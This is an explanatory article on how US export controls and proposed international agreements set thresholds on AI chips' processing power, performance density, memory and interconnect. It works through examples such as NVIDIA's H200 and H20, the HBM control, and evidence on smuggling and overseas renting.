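# Performance and interconnect thresholds for regulating AI chips

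## What a chip threshold measures and what it is for

An AI chip threshold is a value of some measured property of a chip, or of a group of chips, above which a rule applies. The rule may require the seller to get an export licence, or the owner to register the chip and admit inspectors. The United States has used such thresholds in its export controls since 2022, and several groups of researchers have since proposed international agreements that would use similar thresholds to decide which chips governments must track.

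Most of the chips concerned are graphics processors (GPUs), which companies first built for video games but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-center GPU that the American company NVIDIA released in 2022. Newer chips are more powerful, but analysts still measure large stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100.

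### Training and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, chips run text through the model, calculate how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this process for weeks. Inference is using the finished model to answer queries, with the weights held fixed. Training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

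Training and inference are limited by different parts of the chip. In training, the model processes a lot of text at once, so each weight fetched from memory is used in many calculations, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. Two Google researchers, Ma and Patterson (2026), describe two phases of inference in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In "prefill", the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training. In "decode", it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before. The chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. It performs only about two operations per byte read, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so memory is the bottleneck.

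Engineers express this with the "roofline" formula, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak processing power, B is its memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second move between memory and processors) and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the job when I is below P divided by B, and processing power limits it when I is above. For NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the crossover is at about 206 operations per byte. Decoding performs two operations per byte, so it leaves about 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle. This rough estimate agrees with *LIMINAL* (2025), a performance model of decoding hardware, which puts the use of a chip's main arithmetic units at 1% or less when the chip serves few users at once. Serving many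 users together raises the number of operations per byte, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With large batches and short texts, *LIMINAL* finds that arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. "Training needs processing power, inference needs memory bandwidth" is therefore a good rule of thumb, but it does not always hold.

### Four properties of the hardware

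Processing power determines training speed, and it depends on the number format. An H200, for example, performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A threshold therefore has to specify the format or adjust for it. The US score, total processing performance, adjusts for it by multiplying operations per second by bit length.

Memory capacity determines how large a model one chip can hold; a larger model needs several chips. The chip's memory holds both the model's weights and the key-value cache, a running record of the conversation so far, which can grow as large as the weights in long conversations.

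Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate its answer. Dividing bandwidth by the size of the model gives a ceiling on tokens per second for a single user. For a small 8-gigabyte model, the ceiling is 600 on an H200, about 220 on the best gaming card in the table below, and about 6 on phone-type memory.

Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between chips, matters because no single chip can train a leading model. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats high-bandwidth communication between chips as a key requirement for state-of-the-art training. Large models also need several chips for inference, but the messages between them are often small, and Ma and Patterson argue that delay matters more than bandwidth.

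The figures for the H200 and for the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, come from NVIDIA's published specifications. NVIDIA's headline speed for the H200 assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data; the ordinary, or "dense", speed is half as high. The phone column is a rough estimate that uses Ma and Patterson's numbers for one module of low-power memory, the type phones use, not any handset's specification. Phone makers tend to advertise AI speed in low-precision whole-number operations, which are not comparable with the 16-bit figures.

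| | H200 (data center) | RTX 5090 (gaming) | Phone (ballpark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power, dense 16-bit | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 210 trillion FLOP/s | no comparable figure |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Links to other chips | NVLink, 900 GB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s | Wi-Fi or mobile network |

By NVIDIA's figures, the gaming card has about a fifth of the processing power of the H200, a data-center chip, and more than a third of its memory bandwidth. Five of the cards beat one H200 on processing power, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, but each card's link to other chips is about seven times slower than the H200's. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog essay, calls AI chips "very different from normal consumer hardware" and offers price as a test, since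 an H100 costs $40,000. That test works for phones and most laptops but less well for the top gaming cards, which cost far less than an H100 yet have at least a fifth of its raw processing power.

Which property a threshold measures also matters among data-center chips. The Washington think tank IFP explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that the H100 and H200 have the same processor but different memory. They score the same on a threshold for processing power, although NVIDIA claims the H200 is up to twice as fast at inference.

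### Limits on the chip, the cluster and the training run

A limit on the chip is the simplest to apply because a seller can check it against a data sheet. US export controls work mainly this way. In an August 2025 letter, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) listed four metrics that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, already uses: total processing performance, performance density (roughly, performance per area of silicon), interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

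Buyers can combine chips, so a per-chip threshold does not cap their total computing power. IFP argues that per-chip figures have limited strategic relevance when chips can be networked in similar ways, and that performance per dollar matters more. It estimates that a Chinese lab with access to H200s could match an American training cluster built from NVIDIA's next generation of chips by spending about 50% more.

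A limit on the cluster addresses this by counting the total. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a draft AI treaty with commentary, suggests that states could require reports of all clusters larger than 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, but do not choose a number. The right number depends on which activity the rule targets, because initial training of a large model takes far more computing than fine-tuning or running it.

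The third place for a limit is the training run itself, as a cap on the total FLOP that go into one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes this route. Such a cap comes closer to what worries its proponents than a cap on hardware does. But an inspector cannot pick up a FLOP and count it, so the evidence has to come from the machines:

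total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A thousand H200s running at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A hundred of them would need about two and a half years for the same run. In practice, a cap on cluster size therefore limits how quickly someone can finish a run of a given size. Scher and Thiergart use the same arithmetic in a verification method they call compute accounting, in which a data center's operator shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the remaining hours could not have been enough for a forbidden run.

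### Why rules attach to chips

Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It describes a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print such chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor.

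Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for data centers, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Chips already sold are harder to account for, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a census could find nearly all of them because a few multinational companies hold the great majority. They concede that nobody could conclusively prove that there are no secret government data centers.

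A chip count measures what people could do, but the rule is usually about what they actually do. The same H200 can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation, and the chip does basic arithmetic in every case. Scher and Thiergart call even the size of a training run a highly imperfect proxy for risk, since danger can also come from fine-tuning a model or running an existing one, and small models run on a personal laptop. LawAI, a legal research institute, accepts this imperfection in its comments on a Californian policy report. It says a threshold needs to be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and it thinks computing power currently meets that description best.

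### Denying chips to a rival, or binding every member

Export controls deny chips to particular countries, so their thresholds take their meaning from a rival. The House Select Committee on the CCP proposed selling China only chips marginally better than the best it can make in commercial quantities, while holding its total computing power to 10% of America's. Under that formula the line on each chip rises whenever Chinese manufacturing improves, whether or not the chips have become any safer. IFP's case against selling the H200 rests on the same kind of comparison: about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C from Huawei, China's best chip at the time. (Shortly after IFP published, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the sales.)

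The proposed agreements, which include MIRI's draft and "Plan A", would bind all their members, including the countries that design and make the chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Thresholds in these agreements depend on how much computing would let anyone run a dangerous project, which has little to do with the quality of Huawei's chips.

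A chip threshold that works for export controls can fail in a worldwide agreement. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under US export limits, but about six H20s match the processing power of one H200. An agreement that counted only chips above the old export threshold would therefore have missed a whole class of data-center hardware. Export rules also let a company in California buy a hundred thousand H200s, which an agreement would have to cover. If a threshold happens to catch a gaming card, an export rule affects buyers only in some countries, while a worldwide agreement would affect gamers everywhere.

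Aarne and Petrie therefore treat the US definitions as a proof of concept and a starting point, and do not recommend copying the numbers. As evidence that such definitions can work, they write that widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention after BIS revised its definitions in October 2023, which suggests that the revised definitions covered the chips that mattered.

### Unrestricted chips, capped chips and two kinds of error

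An unrestricted chip can be bought and used without a licence, registration or built-in limits. A capped chip is subject to a rule that limits its performance, networking or permitted quantity. The H20 is a product of a cap on performance. Scher and Thiergart describe a cap on networking, under which groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast links among themselves but only very slow links to the outside. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" capped quantity by limiting the number of advanced chips that companies could export to most countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration moved to repeal it in May 2025.

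Most consumer edge compute (the processing power in people's own graphics cards, desktops, laptops and phones) is unrestricted. Whether that is a danger depends largely on covert use, meaning hidden AI training or large-scale inference that a rule forbids or requires people to declare. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It calls covert use a significant challenge for a treaty, since each party needs justified confidence that no other is running a secret project on undeclared chips.

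Any threshold can fail by catching harmless hardware, which wastes money and intrudes on privacy, or by missing dangerous hardware. Scher and Thiergart want to exclude as much equipment as possible from monitoring, partly to spare people such as personal computer owners. But they also describe how a threshold could miss dangerous hardware. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each, all below a threshold of 100,000 H100s, could pool their chips for one large run. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, their hypothetical figure, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

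Failing to cover consumer devices is probably a smaller mistake. Aarne and Petrie doubt that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will ever be feasible. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably requisition that many machines, but it could hardly do so in secret.

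The harm from either error also depends on how the rules treat hardware above the threshold. Aarne and Petrie think the threshold for registering data-center chips could be comparatively low, because a registry costs little and makes it much easier to add oversight later if the chips prove more dangerous than expected. Banning sales at the same threshold would harm ordinary buyers far more, so an agreement may need one threshold for registration and a higher one for prohibition.

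## Thresholds on processing power

The main US control on AI chips is Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. This is an entry in the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The entry sorts chips by two scores, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Anyone with a chip's data sheet and silicon area can quickly calculate both.

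### How to calculate TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the whole entry, including this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural networks consist mostly of long chains of these computations. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The score is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* calculates the score of NVIDIA's H200 as 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is more than three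 times 4,800, the score at which a chip falls under the strictest part of the entry regardless of its size.

Commenters on the October 2022 rule pointed out that its measure, "bits × TOPS", could be calculated in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revised rule of October 2023, replaced it with TPP and gave firmer instructions for the calculation. The method of counting can change a score by a factor of two. NVIDIA's H200 would score 31,664 if the company used its sparse speed, and 7,916 if it counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation. Companies must now use the dense speed and count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. They must also add up all the processing units on the chip, use the bit length of the longer input to each multiplication, and report the number format that gives the highest score.

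BIS takes a chip's peak speed to be the highest figure its maker claims in a manual or brochure. Makers usually want that figure to look large, but a firm that hopes to sell below a threshold has a reason to understate it. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, depend on the designer to tell them what a chip can do. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging firms to presume that advanced logic chips were controlled data-center chips. As the rule stood that February, the presumption could be overcome by a data sheet from an approved designer, or by a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors if a trusted firm packaged the chip. A foundry can estimate the count without relying on the designer's paperwork by multiplying the area of the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre.

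### Number formats

Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes it possible to compare chips built for numbers of different lengths. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so the product is about 15,832 at either length. In the official text's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

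The weighting works as long as halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed and halves the value of each operation. Both assumptions may fail for the 4-bit formats that makers have added to recent chips. The circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks faster than the numbers do, so a designer can fit more than twice as many 4-bit multipliers as 8-bit ones into the same space. A hypothetical chip that performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 36,000. If its maker raises the 4-bit speed to 13,500 trillion operations per second, the TPP rises by half to 54,000, because only the highest-scoring format counts, but a training run that uses 8-bit numbers doesn't get any faster.

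The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives approximately these two scores for NVIDIA's B200 and B300, the successors to the H200, without breaking them down by format. The scores alone don't show that the B300 trains models 50% faster.

The formula can also understate a chip's performance. A chip that handled only 4-bit numbers, at 1,190 trillion operations per second, would have a TPP of 4,760. For a model that works well with 4-bit numbers, it could do 60% as much arithmetic as an H200 running at 8 bits, even though its TPP would be only 30% of the H200's. Regulators could set a separate limit for each number format, but they would then have to revise the rule whenever chipmakers introduced a new one.

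### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone has an obvious weakness. Four chips that score 4,700 each are all below 4,800, and together they have more processing power than an H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density in October 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The formula is:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

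The applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. A maker therefore cannot lower the density by adding a cheap die from an older process to the package.

A hypothetical data-center chip with a TPP of 1,700 and a die area of 250 mm² has a density of 1,700 ÷ 250 = 6.8. That is above the main density threshold of 5.92, so the chip falls under the same paragraph as the H200, even though its TPP is only about a third of 4,800.

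The figure of 5.92 is less arbitrary than it looks. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 has this density if its die measures about 811 mm², close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 860 mm²). Cutting such a chip into three equal pieces would give each a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, and the density test would cover all three because it begins at exactly 1,600.

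The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. Ten chips at 1,590 each have a combined TPP slightly higher than that of one H200, but the entry covers none of the ten. The old workaround therefore still exists, but it costs more because the buyer has to pay for ten packages and the links between them.

### The control lines in 3A090.a and 3A090.b

A data-center chip falls under the entry if it meets any one of these four lines:

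| Line | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers weaker ones that BIS believes a sufficiently well-resourced actor could still use to train large AI systems. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centers, which exempts most gaming cards.

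Under the October 2023 rule, a seller needed a licence to send China a data-center chip covered by paragraph .a, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. For a chip covered by paragraph .b, the seller could instead notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether officials objected.

The hypothetical chip with a TPP of 1,700 falls under .a on a 250 mm² die. If the designer spreads the same circuits over 300 mm², the performance density drops to 5.7 and the chip moves to .b. The chip would fall outside the entry altogether only on a die larger than about 531 mm², which uses more than twice the silicon of the 250 mm² version for the same performance.

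The thresholds appear not to have changed since they took effect in November 2023. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) gives the same .a thresholds for the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted all four thresholds the next month. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge licence applications but did not amend the control list. In April 2026, BIS (2026) returned to the presumption for foundries. A much broader rule followed in November, which left foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that rule's main changes, which do not include new values for TPP or density.

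### Designing to the line

A numerical threshold attaches a large consequence to a small difference. Suppose the only limit is a TPP of 4,800 and a company has a chip that scores 4,850. The company can switch off 2% of the processing units, which lowers the score to about 4,750, and then sell the chip freely. Buyers hardly notice the loss, and the company gains a whole market. Chip designers also know the formula in advance, so they can aim for the highest legal score from the start.

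Lowering the threshold does not remove the incentive to design chips just below it, because some chip will always be the best one below the threshold. A vaguer rule, such as one covering all "chips useful for advanced AI", would give designers no number to aim at, but sellers and customs officers could not tell which chips were legal.

Within a year of setting its 2022 limits, which also covered interconnect speed, BIS learned that chips outside them could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. The density thresholds make it much more expensive for a chip to stay outside the controls. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 4,800 now avoids both paragraphs only if its density is below 1.6. That takes almost 3,000 mm² of advanced silicon, or four very large dies, for less than a third of an H200's TPP. A chip just under 2,400 needs only 750 mm², which fits on a single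 die. The highest TPP a single-die data-center chip can have outside the entry is therefore about 15% of the H200's, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay within that limit.

Paragraph .b addresses the same incentive by giving officials some discretion. If a company weakens a chip just enough to avoid .a, the chip will often fall under .b, and BIS can review the sale before it happens. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay under the density threshold but go against the intention of the rule, and warns that BIS may restrict them later.

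A chip may score just below a limit because regulators fitted the limit to the chip, not because its maker aimed for the limit. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for China for chips with a TPP below 21,000. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 according to Tom's Hardware and 20,919 according to the National Law Review. Regulators seem to have set the limit to fit this chip, since BIS named it as an example of one that could qualify.

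That rule also sets a limit that does not depend on a chip's specifications. A company may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers. Tom's Hardware concludes that companies can no longer sell cut-down versions made only for China. But this can only be true of chips that need a licence, and chips below the 3A090 thresholds do not need one.

### Did smuggling replace legal workarounds?

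Aarne and Petrie claim in one sentence that smuggling replaced legal circumvention after BIS revised its definition in October 2023, but later events support only part of that claim.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of AI chips into China and Hong Kong, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026). Smugglers would have little reason to take such risks if buyers could legally get equally good chips, so the definition probably covered the chips that Chinese buyers wanted most.

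However, weaker chips remained legal, and some of them mattered. In April 2025, the month of Aarne and Petrie's report, BIS sent letters to NVIDIA and AMD that effectively stopped exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. It would hardly have needed to do so if its definition had already covered every chip that concerned it. (BIS approved licences for both chips in August.)

Chinese companies also gained access to chips far above the thresholds by renting them abroad. Compute Law Blog describes two cases, based on press reports. The Shanghai company INF Tech leased time on 2,304 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from an Indonesian telecom company. Tencent signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for most of the 15,000 B200s in a data center near Osaka. Measured by TPP, even half of those 15,000 chips equal about 17,000 H200s. By comparison, the $160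 million in the smuggling case would buy about 4,000 H100s at $40,000 each. Renting was clearly not a minor route, although a single prosecution is weak evidence of how much smuggling there is in total.

Whether this renting was legal is now disputed. The National Law Review reports that BIS claimed in its November 2026 rule that it had required a licence since 2023 for chips going to a foreign data center whose main user is a Chinese company. Many companies had understood the older rule differently.

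The 2023 definition therefore seems to have largely stopped makers from selling China chips nearly as good as the restricted ones, which is a narrower claim than Aarne and Petrie's. China still had legal access to weaker chips, and to strong chips rented in other countries. Renting would be less of a problem under a worldwide agreement that registered chips wherever they were, since the rule would apply regardless of the customer's nationality.

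### What peak processing power leaves out

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real programs reach only part of it, so a chip with a higher TPP may not be faster in practice. The MI325X has a TPP 31% higher than the H200's. But if a training program reached 40% of the peak on the H200 and 30% on the MI325X (hypothetical figures), the H200 would perform 396 trillion useful operations per second and the MI325X 390 trillion.

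Software is one cause of such differences. It divides a model's calculations among the processing units and schedules the movement of data, which affects how long the units sit idle. Better software can make a chip faster years after its sale without changing its TPP. Even so, regulators have a good reason to use peak performance. If BIS scored chips by their measured speed, a company could submit a chip with poor software, pass the test and then release an update.

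TPP also does not account for the links between chips, so total TPP can greatly overstate the capability of a training cluster whose chips often wait for one another's data.

Memory matters most when a chip is generating text, because decoding for a single user leaves nearly all of the H200's arithmetic capacity idle. If NVIDIA disabled 85% of the H200's processing power and left its memory unchanged, the TPP would drop to about 2,375, low enough to fall outside 3A090 on a die of 750 mm² or more. The chip could still perform about 31 operations for each byte it read, far more than the two that decoding needs, so it would generate text for that user almost as fast as before.

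## Thresholds on memory

An H200 with most of its processing power switched off would still generate text quickly. NVIDIA has sold a similar chip, the H20, which it designed for China and which has about 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. The H20 counts as a weak chip under thresholds on processing power, but it would not under a threshold on memory. Regulators who want a memory threshold have to decide whether to measure the memory's speed or its size, and whether to measure finished chips or the memory inside them.

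### How bandwidth limits the speed of text

The ceiling on a single query's speed depends on the model's active weights, the ones that it uses for each token and that the chip therefore has to read each time:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, needs 70 GB to store them at 8 bits (one byte) each. If the model is "dense", it uses every weight for every token, so the chip must read all 70 GB to generate each one. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second and can therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second. The H200 reads 4,800 GB per second and can generate at most 69.

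The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, yet it is only 20% faster here because arithmetic takes up so little of the time. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, two per weight. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond, but reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds.

*The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites an estimate that the H20 is 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the US bars from China. The H20's memory bandwidth is also about 20% higher than the H100's 3,350 GB/s, so the estimate makes sense for inference that depends on bandwidth, but it does not hold for all inference.

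### Serving many queries at once

A company with many users usually runs queries in batches. All the queries in a batch share each reading of the weights, so two take barely longer than one, and the total output nearly doubles. Larger batches need more arithmetic, and eventually processing power becomes the limit. For the 70 GB model, this happens at about 37 simultaneous queries on an H20 and 206 on an H200, if the conversations are very short.

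Longer conversations change the result because each has its own key-value cache, the running record of the text so far. The chip has to store every cache and read it again for each token. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Once the model is loaded, the H20 has 26 GB left for caches and the H200 has 71 GB.

The speeds below are theoretical maximums for the 70 GB model. The cache sizes are hypothetical, and the calculation excludes the memory that other software uses.

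| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| One query | 57 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |
| 26 queries with 1 GB caches | 1,080 tokens/s | 1,300 tokens/s |
| As many 1 GB caches as fit | 1,080 tokens/s (26 queries) | 2,420 tokens/s (71 queries) |
| As many 0.1 GB caches as fit | 2,110 tokens/s (260 queries) | 14,100 tokens/s (710 queries) |

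The H200 is anywhere from 20% faster to almost seven times as fast, depending on the job. Both chips run out of processing power first in short conversations, where the ratio of their speeds matches the ratio of their TPPs, and run out of memory first in long ones. To judge how good a chip is at inference, a regulator therefore needs all three specifications in the table and some idea of what people will use the chip for.

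### Capacity decides which models fit

The 70 GB model fits on one H20 but not on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. Storing the weights at 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 GB, which is still too large for the RTX 5090.

A model that doesn't fit in the gaming card's memory can still run, but very slowly. The owner could keep the remaining weights in the computer's main memory and send them to the card over a much slower connection. With the 8-bit version, 38 GB would have to reach the card for every token. That takes about 0.6 seconds at 64 GB/s, the one-way speed of the card's PCIe link, so the owner would get fewer than two tokens per second.

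Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. A hypothetical model with 1,000 GB of weights might use 40 GB of them for each token. Storing all the weights takes at least eight H200s or eleven H20s, but the chips read less data per token than they do for the 70 GB dense model. A limit on memory capacity restricts such a model more than a limit on memory bandwidth does.

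Capacity is also easy to add up across chips. One proposed limit for a whole cluster, 1,280 GB, would allow nine H200s or thirteen H20s. However, a limit in gigabytes, unlike TPP, does not adjust for bit length, so it becomes less strict as developers learn to store weights in fewer bits. The same memory holds twice as many parameters at 4 bits as at 8, and the same bandwidth delivers them twice as fast.

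### Why reasoning models and agents need more memory

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. On an H20, the 70 GB model takes about nine seconds to write a 500-token answer, but almost six minutes if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. An H200 would shorten the longer wait by only about a minute, despite its far greater processing power.

Developers also generate a lot of text during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely. If a training run needs ten billion tokens of attempts, one H20 would take 107 days to generate them at the 1,080 tokens per second in the table, and a thousand H20s would take about two and a half hours. Chips that are poor at conventional training can therefore do much of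 the work in reinforcement learning.

The Institute for Progress argues that export controls failed to keep up with this change, because BIS designed them when inference played a small part in developing leading models. It cites an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that in February 2024, before reasoning models became common, inference accounted for 40% of the use of the company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

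Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, also increase the need for memory capacity. Each tool's output is added to the conversation, so the cache keeps growing. If each agent has a 10 GB cache, an H20 can hold two agents' caches alongside the 70 GB model, and an H200 can hold seven.

But agents also read a great deal, and their reading speed depends on processing power. With the 70 GB model, an H20 takes at least 4.7 seconds to process a 10,000-token document, and an H200 takes at least 0.7 seconds. A memory limit would do less to slow an agent that reads long documents and writes short answers than one that reasons at length.

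### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS put a threshold on memory itself, namely the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes the new paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the memory ÷ its area in square millimetres

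The H200 has six stacks of HBM, each supplying about 800 GB/s. To avoid the control, a stack would have to cover at least 400 mm², nearly half the area of the largest die a lithography machine can print. Ordinary memory is well below the threshold. The phone-type module with a bandwidth of 51 GB/s would have to be smaller than 26 mm² to reach it.

As with performance density, dividing by area makes it harder to evade the rule by selling two smaller, half-speed stacks instead of one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *New BIS License Type C71* (2024) announced a licence exception that allowed some trade in certain less advanced HBM.

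The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it controlled HBM because advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM provides. The control also affects the number of chips that China makes for itself, which a limit on finished American chips cannot do. Huawei can design a processor with any TPP it likes, but without HBM it has to pair that processor with much slower memory.

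China had few other sources of HBM. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) estimated that China produced almost none in 2025 and would make enough in 2026 for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained HBM from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

However, news of the planned control leaked almost six months before it took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to *The H20 Problem*. Buyers can store memory stacks, so a control on such a component loses much of its early effect if they know it is coming.

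The rule also exempted HBM already packaged with a processor. A Korean company could no longer freely sell HBM stacks to Huawei, but NVIDIA could still ship similar memory to China inside an H20. The exemption makes some sense if the rule is meant to limit Chinese chip production, because the buyer of an H20 can't move its memory into a Huawei chip. But it defeats the purpose of limiting how much inference China can do.

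### The H20 case

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for a data-center chip of its size. The thresholds in force did not limit memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the chip 4,000 GB/s. NVIDIA also kept NVLink, its fast connection between chips, at up to 900 GB/s, the same as on the H200.

By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that this was about 1.3 million chips, in addition to roughly a million already in China, and urged BIS to stop the shipments.

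The government had already acted when the piece appeared, but the news was not yet public. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that officials had told it on 9 April it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

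Memory and links are worth considering together because linked chips can combine their memory bandwidth. Eight H20s can each hold an eighth of the 70 GB model and read their shares at the same time, which in theory raises the ceiling for a single query from 57 to 457 tokens per second. But the chips have to exchange results for every token, so they get close to that speed only if their links are fast.

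The filing confirms which properties mattered but does not put numbers on them. The numbers in circulation come from a Financial Times report about a notice that Intel sent its Chinese customers. As TrendForce (2025) relays it, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of these limits:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s of the two combined

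These figures don't fit NVIDIA's filing very well. A chip with 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would need a licence under Intel's limits, but it would have only half the H20's memory bandwidth. BIS may have worded its letters to the two companies differently, or NVIDIA may have simplified the wording for investors. The numbers will remain second-hand until BIS or one of the companies publishes a letter.

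investingLive, summarising the same report, writes that the H20 far exceeds the limits. That is clearly true of the two that include memory. The H20's NVLink connections alone do not reach the limit for input and output, and its other ports would have to add 200 GB/s to get there. If the reported numbers are right, the H20 needed a licence mainly because of its memory.

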